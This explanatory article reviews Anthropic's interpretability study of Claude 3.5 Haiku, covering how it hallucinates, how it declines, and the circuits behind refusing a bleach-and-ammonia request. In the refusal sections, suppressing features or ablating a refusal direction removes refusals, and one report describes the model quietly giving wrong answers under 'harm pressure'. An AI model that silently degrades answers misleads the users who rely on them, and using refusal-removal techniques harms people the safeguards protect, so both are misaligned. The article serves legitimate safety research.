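# Hallucination, refusal and a jailbreak in Claude 3.5 Haiku: three case studies from Anthropic's 2025 "Biology" paper

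## How the researchers traced the model's computation

A large language model is a computer program that learns from text how to continue text. Its developers design the training procedure but do not write the rules the program ends up following, and the trained model produces no readable record of how it reached a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to describe a model's internal steps in terms people can follow. On 27 March 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a long study in this field, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024, computes its answers to a range of prompts.

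In three of their case studies, Lindsey and colleagues examine answers that Claude withholds or should have withheld. The first is about hallucination, where a model makes up a false statement and presents it as fact. They investigate why Claude sometimes says it lacks the information and sometimes invents an answer. In the second, they examine why Claude refuses harmful requests. The third is about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request so that a model complies with what it would normally refuse, and they investigate why it got Claude to begin answering. Declining for lack of knowledge and refusing a harmful request can look much alike to a user, but the researchers traced them to different groups of internal components, so they are best thought of as two behaviours.

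### Tokens, layers and training

Claude 3.5 Haiku reads and writes text one token (a word, word fragment or punctuation mark) at a time. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which two kinds of layers read from and add to in turn. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within a single position, using simple units called neurons. Attention layers move information between positions, and an attention pattern shows how strongly each position draws on the ones before it.

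In pretraining, the model learned to predict general text. Finetuning then taught it to behave as the Assistant, a helpful and safe character, in conversations with a human user. Some components in the case studies seem to come from pretraining and others from finetuning. For instance, the harmful-request features behind refusal are active mainly in conversations between a human and the Assistant, which suggests that they come from finetuning.

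### Replacing neurons with features

In 2025, most researchers in the field thought it hopeless to look for a model's intermediate steps in its neurons, because a typical neuron is active on many unrelated inputs. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Anthropic addressed the problem by training a second network that does the same work with more readable parts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had introduced the transcoder, a network that imitates what an MLP layer does to its input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the methods paper published alongside the case studies, extended the idea across layers. Its cross-layer transcoder consists of features, each of which reads the residual stream at one layer and activates only if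 its input passes a threshold. An active feature can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the real MLP outputs and penalises it for having many features active at once.

The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers read passages on which a feature is active and give it a label such as "Texas" or "say a capital". The labels are rough. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features even in simple addition, where they could check a feature against every possible input, and they expected more trouble with "dozens of gradations of refusal features".

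The researchers replace Claude's MLP neurons with the features to build an approximate copy, called the replacement model. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which stand for whatever part of the original activity the features fail to reproduce. They also copy the attention patterns from Claude's own run on that prompt. These corrections make the copy's output match Claude's exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for password-stealing malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal had come from.

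### Reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram, for one prompt and one output token, of which features raised or lowered which others and the output. Each arrow, or edge, from a source *s* to a target *t* has a size:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the effective weight from the source to the target. That weight adds up all the direct routes from the source's output to the target's input, including routes through attention from an earlier token position. These routes are linear because the researchers hold the attention patterns and a rescaling step inside the model fixed. The input to any feature is therefore the sum of its incoming edges.

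A negative edge means that the source's activity pushed the target down. If one feature contributes +3 to a target and another contributes −4, the total is −1 and the target stays off, even though something in the prompt would otherwise have switched it on. Ameisen and colleagues found a simple example of negative edges in a small 18-layer model completing a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays. Basketball features had positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

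By default, the graphs show only active features, so they leave out any feature that others have suppressed. This matters for hallucination, because the features that make the Assistant say it can't answer are on by default, and questions about familiar names turn them off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names.

The raw graphs are also too big to read, with up to millions of edges for a short prompt. An automatic pruning step cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold while reducing the behaviour explained by about a fifth, but the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group related features by hand and draw each group as a single box, so the diagrams in the case studies depend a good deal on human judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method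 that worked well enough. They did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge.

Because attention patterns are fixed, the graphs also can't explain why the model moved information from one token to another, only show that it did. When Claude correctly picked option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature active on the correct option but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues reported that this problem made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. The jailbreak case has a similar gap.

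### Testing a graph in the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, which can produce the same output as Claude by a different route, so the graph is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it with interventions, in which they force a group of features up or down in Claude itself and observe what changes. They give the strength of an intervention as a multiple of a reference activation, so "−10×" means minus ten times that activation.

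Lindsey and colleagues introduced the procedure with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. Suppressing the "Dallas" features in Claude weakened the "Texas" features, left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model had not merely memorised the sentence about Dallas, though the graph also showed a weaker shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

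Some interventions are much better evidence than others. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers have to choose a layer up to which they apply the change, and they hold the model's activity at the altered values before that layer. Within this range, the direct effects on other features are guaranteed to agree with the graph, so agreement confirms it only trivially. Beyond the chosen layer, the prediction can fail because a mechanism missing from the graph may outweigh the predicted effect, or because a path of several steps may exist in the replacement model but not in Claude. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in what Claude writes, because the method doesn't guarantee that these will match the graph.

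Even so, the tests are coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, kept attention patterns fixed during the test, and tried several layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. As a safeguard, they set their labels and groups before measuring any effects. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of switching the first feature off. The rank correlation was 0.72. Predictions were reasonably accurate a few layers after a change but much less accurate in later layers.

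The case studies are also selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They called the published cases "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a certain context in a certain model. The cases do not show how often Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same mechanisms on other prompts. The researchers suspected that the mechanisms generalise but could not guarantee it.

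### What later work found about the method

Other groups soon adopted the method. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind presented replications and extensions on small open models. Attribution graphs are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one company's models. However, this work does not check the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which outsiders cannot inspect in the same way.

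The most specific criticism concerns the cross-layer transcoder itself. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tested one on a toy network that computes a logical function in two known steps. The transcoder reproduced the outputs but replaced the two-step circuit with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The paper attributes this to the penalty for active features. Once a feature is active, letting it write to one more layer adds little to the penalty, whereas activating a second feature adds a lot, so training favours an early feature that produces the result directly. The evidence from real language models is weaker, because nobody knows their true circuits. Anthropic's researchers had already described a related failure on their Transformer Circuits Thread, in which a transcoder imitating a tiny network that computes absolute values can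 diverge from that network's mechanism.

If this bias affects Claude's transcoder too, the graphs in the three case studies may leave out intermediate steps, and a direct edge between two features is weak evidence that Claude has no step in between. The interventions that changed Claude's answers are less exposed to this bias because they took place in the original model, but they are still open to doubt. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several interpretability methods, including causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. Their warning applies to interpretability in general, not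 specifically to attribution graphs.

By late 2026 some researchers doubted that the second network had been necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the early evidence for superposition and could study networks directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with supporting measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they reported that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they reported that steering a model's behaviour with selected neurons works about as well as using trained methods.

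A graph made of the model's own neurons would not need a replacement model, so it would avoid the main weakness of the 2025 work, which is that the replacement model can be unfaithful to the original. It is less clear whether anyone could read such a graph. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Claude's transcoder uses only 235 features per token, but it has a large reconstruction error, and the neuron and feature counts measure different things.

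Lindsey and colleagues called their method a "stepping stone" from the start and doubted that cross-layer transcoders would last. Anthropic's team has since moved much of its effort to other work. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had shifted from the long-term goal of fully decomposing models to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they do not put into words.

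## Why the model admits ignorance or makes up an answer

Lindsey and colleagues tested what Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it has nothing to recall by prompting it about an invented person, Michael Batkin. They first gave the model only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside any conversation. The model continued with "Pickleball" and described the game. Pretraining teaches this behaviour, since a sentence that starts this way nearly always ends with a sport. When they asked the Assistant which sport Batkin plays, the same model apologised and said it could not find a record of a sports figure by that name.

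Finetuning must therefore have introduced a mechanism that suppresses the guess. The researchers looked for it in the attribution graph for "I", the first token of the apology.

### The default to decline

The graph contains two competing pathways. Features related to sports make the model more likely to name a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features makes it more likely to apologise. On the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" features had the stronger effect, and the model apologised. These features are also active in other conversations when the Assistant questions the premise of a request or states that it has too little information.

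They seem to be on by default because they get direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a human and the Assistant. They also get input from unknown-name features. The tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names activate the unknown-name features, so these also seem to come on whenever a name appears. The unknown-name features are active on surnames in general, and the researchers inferred their label from their place in the circuit.

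Lindsey and colleagues asked the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan to find out what lets the model answer. Features specific to Jordan activated a group of known-entity and known-answer features, which are active when a user asks about something the model is likely to know. These features inhibit both the unknown-name and the "can't answer" features. On the Jordan prompt, both of those inhibited groups were at most 10% as active as on the Batkin prompt, and the model answered "Basketball".

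To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the Assistant features always add 5 to the "can't answer" features. For Batkin, the unknown-name features add 3 and the known-answer features subtract only 1, so the total is +7 and the model declines. For Jordan, the unknown-name features add nothing and the known-answer features subtract 6, so the total is −1 and the "can't answer" features stay off. The model can decline even when the known-answer features are partly active. In the real experiment, they were active on the Batkin prompt at 28% of their level for Jordan.

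Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes this circuit as on by default for "any given question". Lindsey and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their graph "suggests" this. Their published evidence comes from a handful of short questions about people.

### Turning the features up and down

If the circuit works this way, changing the features in Claude itself should make it guess about Batkin and decline to answer about Jordan. The table shows the probabilities Lindsey and colleagues measured for the first token of the reply, where "I" starts an apology.

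| Question about | Features changed | Strength | First token of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | "I" 99.7%, "Chess" 0.01% |
| Batkin | Known-answer | +5× | "Chess" 51%, "Tennis" 14%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10× | "Chess" 39%, "Tennis" 11.5% |
| Batkin | Unknown-name | −20× | "Chess" 88%, "I" about 1% |
| Jordan | None | – | "Basketball" 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20× | "I" 54%, "Basketball" 34% |
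| Jordan | Known-answer | −20× | An opening bracket 91%, "No" 5% |
| Jordan | Unknown-name | +20× | "Basketball" 99% |

All three changes on the Batkin prompt had the predicted effect, and each time the model's most likely answer was chess. The results on the Jordan prompt were more mixed. Raising the "can't answer" features made an apology the most likely reply. Suppressing the known-answer features produced a bracket followed by words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", but also by "Playoffs", which doesn't.

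The intervention in the last row failed. In the graph, unknown-name features activate the "can't answer" features, so raising the unknown-name features twentyfold should have pushed the model towards an apology. Instead, the "can't answer" features stayed at about 8% of their Batkin level, and stronger steering broke the model's output before it produced a refusal. Jordan's known-answer features remained fully active, so they may have suppressed the "can't answer" features. Even so, the link from unknown names to declining looks weaker than the Batkin graph alone suggests.

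The researchers needed strengths far above anything the features reached on the original prompts, and they concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism. If these features alone determined the decision, raising the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt to about their Jordan level should be enough to produce a guess. Such extreme settings may also put the model in states it never enters in normal use. The experiments are therefore good evidence of the direction in which each group of features pushes, but much weaker evidence of how much each group contributes to an ordinary answer.

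### A paper Andrej Karpathy did not write

In the next example, Lindsey and colleagues asked the unaltered model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a member of their own team, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

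For Batson, none of the known-answer features found earlier were active, and the "can't answer" features produced the reply, much as they had for Batkin. For Karpathy, several known-answer and known-entity features were active, though only weakly compared with the Jordan prompt, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. The researchers suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name, which turned off the default to decline even though it did not have a reliable answer. It then chose something plausible for a deep-learning researcher. A famous paper's title is the kind of error to expect here, because *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that models tend to name more familiar entities when they hallucinate, such as a better-known director when asked who made a film.

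When the known-answer features were raised 5× on the Batson prompt, the model described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers but still would not give a title. At 15×, it called him an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", a work on ethics in business. Suppressing the same features on the Karpathy prompt made the unknown-name and "can't answer" features more active and eventually led the model to decline. When it declined, it asked for more context but still said that Karpathy had written numerous influential papers.

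The model had some relevant knowledge about Karpathy when it credited him with a paper he didn't write. Its guess drew on the fact that he works on deep learning, and one of its longer replies, after the false attribution, named a paper he did co-write. Anthropic wrote in its summary that such misfires can happen when Claude recognises a name "but doesn't know anything else about that person", which overstates the model's ignorance in Karpathy's case.

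Lindsey and colleagues saw signs of primitive "metacognitive" circuits through which the model knows the extent of its own knowledge. A more modest reading is that the known-answer features respond to how familiar a name is. Familiarity is usually a good guide, because a model that has often met a name in training has usually also met facts about the person. Both readings predict the same behaviour for Jordan and Batkin. Only the modest reading predicts that the model will answer when a person's name is familiar but it can't reliably recall their papers. Claude did answer in that case, which favours the modest reading, although a single prompt can't settle the matter.

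Playing a role can also lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to say "I don't know" when it has the answer. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar told the model to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without the instruction, it correctly answered 3√3. Kauvar studied only one attribution graph, which showed features for young children and role-play boosting the "I don't know" response, together with a feature for problems that cannot easily be solved. That last feature was inactive when the preschool character was asked for the square root of 25, and the character answered. Raising the feature made the character more likely to decline.

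### Earlier evidence from Gemma

The idea that models contain a signal for recognised names predates the work on Claude. In November 2024, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues published *Do I Know This Entity?*, a study of Google's small open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into features, to find features active on one group and not the other.

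The best features worked across all four types of entity and sat in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The autoencoders were trained only on the base model, before it was finetuned for chat, but the features also changed the chat model's behavior. On 100 questions about unknown entities, raising the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time. Raising the known-entity feature made it decline only slightly less often. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that finetuning had probably repurposed an existing recognition mechanism. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

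Activating a feature for unknown entities was enough to make Gemma decline to answer about a famous basketball player, whereas activating Claude's unknown-name features had no such effect. The models and the methods both differ, so it is hard to tell why the results do. Ferrando and colleagues also had to steer Gemma strongly, at about twice the size of its normal activity in the layers they steered.

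Raising the unknown-entity feature also made later parts of Gemma attend less to the name, including the parts that retrieve facts about it. The Claude graphs could not show this effect because they hold attention fixed. Recognition may therefore affect whether the model retrieves a fact, as well as whether it answers.

Ferrando and colleagues called these features a possible form of self-knowledge, but warned that they might be specific to recalling facts. In a separate experiment, they excluded questions that a Gemma chat model declined to answer and looked for features that distinguished its correct answers from its errors. The best feature scored 73.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, so the model had some internal sign of a coming mistake, but it was far from reliable.

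### Do familiar names predict invented answers?

Later tests support the existence of a familiarity signal but indicate that it plays a smaller role in hallucination than the Karpathy case might suggest. The most direct support comes from *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), which tested twelve open models on the names of 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. In every model family, a simple classifier could separate real names from invented ones using the model's internal activity before it began its answer.

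Of the four models whose answers Brzezinka checked for declining, only Google's Gemma-4-12B ever declined. It did so 533 of 1,200 times on real names and 246 of 400 times on invented ones. The other three, from the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 families, never declined in 1,600 answers each. Developers therefore may or may not train a model to decline by default. Gemma's rate of declining also varied by subject, from 52–64% of answers about real people to only 3% of those about cities.

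Brzezinka then steered Gemma along the direction that separates familiar from unfamiliar athletes. Making famous athletes look unfamiliar raised the rate at which Gemma declined from 24% to 100%. Making obscure and invented athletes look familiar cut that rate from 73% to zero, and Gemma fluently made up biographies for them. Random changes of the same size never made the model decline. This result is cleaner than the one for Claude, although it doesn't prove that Gemma relies on the same direction when it isn't steered.

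In an earlier study of the Polish Bielik models, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Brzezinka could use a familiarity signal to separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but the signal was much less informative about whether the model's answer was accurate. Models can also mistake an invented name for a familiar one. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of made-up names.

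*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on 2,925 questions that required choosing between scientists. The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity were the main cause of hallucination. For one Claude setting, the error rate fell from 34% to 17%. The paper attributes the errors to associations between a person and a particular award, institution or field, which can override what the question asks. Choosing between scientists is a different task from naming a paper from memory, so the result does not refute the account of the Karpathy error, but it counts against a general rule that fame causes hallucination.

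Models can also make up answers when the name is unfamiliar. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four small chat models about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 kinds of fact. The models often answered anyway, placing the non-existent "Tedoso Hall" in the United States, for example. The researchers measured how well a single linear formula could turn a model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. The better the formula worked for a kind of fact, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Lu and colleagues suspect that such facts make it easy for a model to produce a plausible answer even about an unfamiliar subject, but they have not tested that mechanism directly.

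Claude's default of declining to answer may not be typical either. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models on questions that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. For each question, they subtracted the score of the model's strongest "I don't know" token from the score of its strongest answering token. Support for answering usually built up through the earlier layers, while support for abstaining came late and was often too weak to outweigh it. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. This is close to the opposite of the account of Claude, in which declining comes first and recognition has to overcome it.

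The two findings are not strictly comparable, because missing information is a different problem from an unfamiliar name. The newer circuit is also more complicated than its summary suggests. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that promote answering, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than from answering to abstaining. Those components apparently also help to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

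Some evidence suggests that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answers are right, beyond whether it will decline to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a Llama model that declined 62.9% of questions in one set with a Qwen model that declined 1.7%. A classifier reading Llama's internal activity predicted wrong or withheld answers about 25 percentage points better than one that saw only the question. The advantage was still about 21 points with the withheld answers removed, so most of Llama's signal separated right answers from wrong ones. Some of that signal could still reflect familiarity, since models tend to be more accurate about things that appeared often in their training data.

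### Training that rewards guessing

The work on circuits doesn't explain why training would produce a model that guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the guessing to how models are trained and tested. Its argument applies to language models in general and doesn't depend on what happens inside them.

It begins with pretraining. A model that produces only true statements must in effect be able to tell true statements from plausible false ones, so Kalai and colleagues derived a lower limit on its errors from how badly it does at that easier task:

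error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

Here δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is normally small after pretraining. The middle term is small for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This matches the pickleball answer, which Claude gave while working as a plain text predictor.

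Finetuning could correct the habit, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

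The two accounts mostly cover different questions, and they fit together fairly well. Kalai and colleagues explain why training leaves models inclined to guess, while Lindsey and colleagues describe what determines whether one trained model guesses or declines on particular prompts. Anthropic trained Claude to avoid making things up, and the "can't answer" features look like a result of that training. Three of the models Brzezinka tested could distinguish real names from invented ones internally but never declined, as one would expect if their training had never rewarded declining.

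They do point to different remedies. If scoring is the main problem, developers should stop penalising "I don't know". The Karpathy error suggests this may not be enough, because Claude already had a working default to decline and a familiar name turned it off. Better scoring could still help if it taught the model to check for the particular fact as well as the name. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model under different scoring rules and comparing how strongly a merely familiar name suppresses their "can't answer" features.

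## How the model comes to refuse a harmful request

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or for cleaning with ammonia. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for an advertisement for cleaning with both, it refused, because mixing them produces toxic chloramine gas. No single word in the request is harmful, so the model has to combine the words with a fact about chemistry. It refused here because of information it had, whereas it apologised in the Michael Batkin case because it lacked information.

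### From two cleaning products to a refusal

Finetuning taught Claude to begin refusals with "I apologize", so the researchers built their attribution graph for the word "I". In the graph, features for "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia" activate a group of features for the dangers of mixing these and similar household products, such as vinegar. These danger features, together with features for a human's request to the Assistant, activate the harmful-request features. The harmful-request features activate features for situations in which the Assistant should refuse, which activate features that promote "I" as the first word of a refusal. The last three groups are less distinct in the model than in the diagram.

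In a side branch of the graph, the danger features activate another group of features, which is active when the Assistant warns a user. A warning would have been a reasonable reply to this request, but the Assistant features and the refusal features both inhibit the warning group. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that finetuning pushed the model so strongly towards its standard apology that the apology now suppresses the warning.

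### Three tests of the explanation

The researchers then suppressed one part of the circuit at a time in Claude itself and recorded the reply.

Suppressing the danger features weakened both the refusal chain and the warning features, and Claude wrote the advertisement. The words "bleach" and "ammonia" were still in the prompt, so the refusal must have depended on knowing what happens when they are mixed. Claude eventually added a warning. The researchers had not suppressed any features in the reply, so the danger features could become active again once Claude had written "bleach" and "ammonia" itself.

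Suppressing the harmful-request features stopped Claude from refusing straight away but did not remove its knowledge of the danger. It wrote something closer to a public safety notice than to an advertisement. Knowing that a mixture is dangerous is therefore a separate step from treating the request as one to refuse.

In the third test, the researchers suppressed the features that recognise a conversation between a human and the Assistant. Claude stopped refusing but immediately gave a warning, as the graph predicted, because the features that normally suppress the warning group were now weak. This is probably the best evidence of the three, since few other explanations would predict a more cautious opening from a model that has stopped refusing. If the suppressed features only helped to trigger refusals, for example, Claude should have become more compliant.

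The interventions were at −2× or −3×, milder than those in the hallucination experiments, so extreme settings are less of a concern here. But each result is a single reply to a single prompt, generated by choosing the model's most likely token at every step, so the tests don't show how often Claude would have replied differently.

### Refusal features across many requests

Lindsey and colleagues also used the transcoder to estimate how strongly features are connected across prompts, giving more weight to connections between features that tend to be active together. They found that a general harmful-request feature receives input from features for particular kinds of harm, such as assassination and blackmail, and connects onward to refusal features deeper in the model. The features for particular harms are not specific to conversations with the Assistant.

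Lindsey and colleagues also built attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from the SORRY-Bench dataset and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Claude refused, and they were strongly connected to one another in the general weights. Their effects on the rest of the model fell into loose groups by meaning. The researchers concluded that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

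Connections of this kind are a useful but unreliable guide to what a feature does. In a preliminary note from May 2026, Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten small groups of similar-looking features and asked which feature in each group would change a model's answer when suppressed. They scored its rankings on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the passages on which each feature was most active, and 0.381 when also given the feature's strongest onward connections.

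### Is refusal a single direction?

The finding of several dozen features seems to conflict with a well-known earlier result that refusal is mediated by a single direction in a model's residual stream. The numbers in the residual stream can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and a concept as a direction in which the point moves. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found the refusal direction by taking the average activity of chat models on harmful instructions and subtracting the average on harmless ones. Removing this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

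Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that this direction was one of many. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they identified whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every direction *r* of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

where the *b*s are perpendicular directions that each control refusal. Two perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because changing one may alter the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that stay unaffected when another is changed, and found several. Lindsey and colleagues thought the cone a better match for their loosely grouped features than a single direction.

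They also doubted that the 2024 direction represented refusal, and suggested that it might represent harm in general. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this distinction in open models. At the last token of the user's instruction, the models' activity depended mainly on whether the instruction was harmful, but at the last token of the whole prompt, some formatting tokens later, it depended on whether the model was going to refuse. The researchers used this difference to find separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

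Adding either direction could make a model refuse a harmless instruction, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. After a harmless instruction, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm and told it to answer "No" or "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, and the researchers agreed that their refusal direction may mostly make the model produce the words of a refusal. *HARC* (2026) proposes a more robust form of safety training that uses the same two directions.

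Zhao and colleagues' result counts against reading the refusal direction as harm in general, at least in the models they tested. But it fits the bleach and ammonia circuit well, where the model also recognises the harm before it forms the refusal. They also found that the harmfulness direction varied more across kinds of risk than the refusal direction did. Lindsey and colleagues had asked whether refusal works by combining many specific harms into a few general concepts, and how few those are.

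Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They compared 11 kinds of refusal in three open models, including refusals of harmful requests, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions with missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more of everything, including harmless requests, and the main difference was the style of refusal. For example, some directions produced moral objections and others produced terse expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus many specialised ones.

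The researchers also found that safety refusals clustered apart from refusals based on missing information or ability. When they removed a direction derived from safety refusals, most safety refusals disappeared, but the models still turned down roughly 30–50% of the requests in the other group. The two behaviours are therefore distinct in these models but share some mechanisms. None of the 11 kinds of refusal was quite the same as failing to recognise a name.

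### When a refusal feature leads to a wrong answer

Refusal features can also affect replies that don't look like refusals. In a preliminary note from November 2025, Anthropic researchers Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, an effect they call harm pressure. Guessing would give about the same accuracy, so the model's answers had become useless to the user without being reliably wrong.

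Claude still seemed to recognise the right answer. A "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The errors arose in the attention layers, where certain components normally pick out the right option and pass it on. Features that detect harm interacted with a "refuse and redirect" feature to reduce attention to that option, and Claude often chose the wrong one. In ordinary conversations, the "refuse and redirect" feature is active when the Assistant notices harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing this feature alone restored accuracy to 93%.

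The note covers attention, which the bleach and ammonia graph could not explain because attribution graphs hold attention fixed. Its findings also make it less likely that Claude first selected the right answer and then swapped it for the wrong one. If it had, the attention components would still have favoured the right option, and they often did not.

The role of harm detection is less certain. Suppressing a harm-detection feature on the right option did not consistently undo the effect, although raising it on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suspect that harm detection is spread over more features and layers than refusal is. Multiple-choice questions also don't always make models more cautious. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that two small open models answered multiple-choice questions about hazardous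 subjects even when they usually refused the open-ended versions.

### Where refusal features come from

Harm pressure had no effect on the base model, which answered all 129 questions correctly despite the added statements. Finetuning must therefore have played some part, but Goel and colleagues could not tell whether it created the "refuse and redirect" mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

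Lindsey and colleagues had proposed that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that finetuning then connects these to general harmful-request features, which trigger a refusal. The connections they found between features fit this account. Features for specific dangers, such as backdoors in software, are active mostly on the kind of text used in pretraining, and they feed into harmful-request features that are active mostly in conversations with the Assistant.

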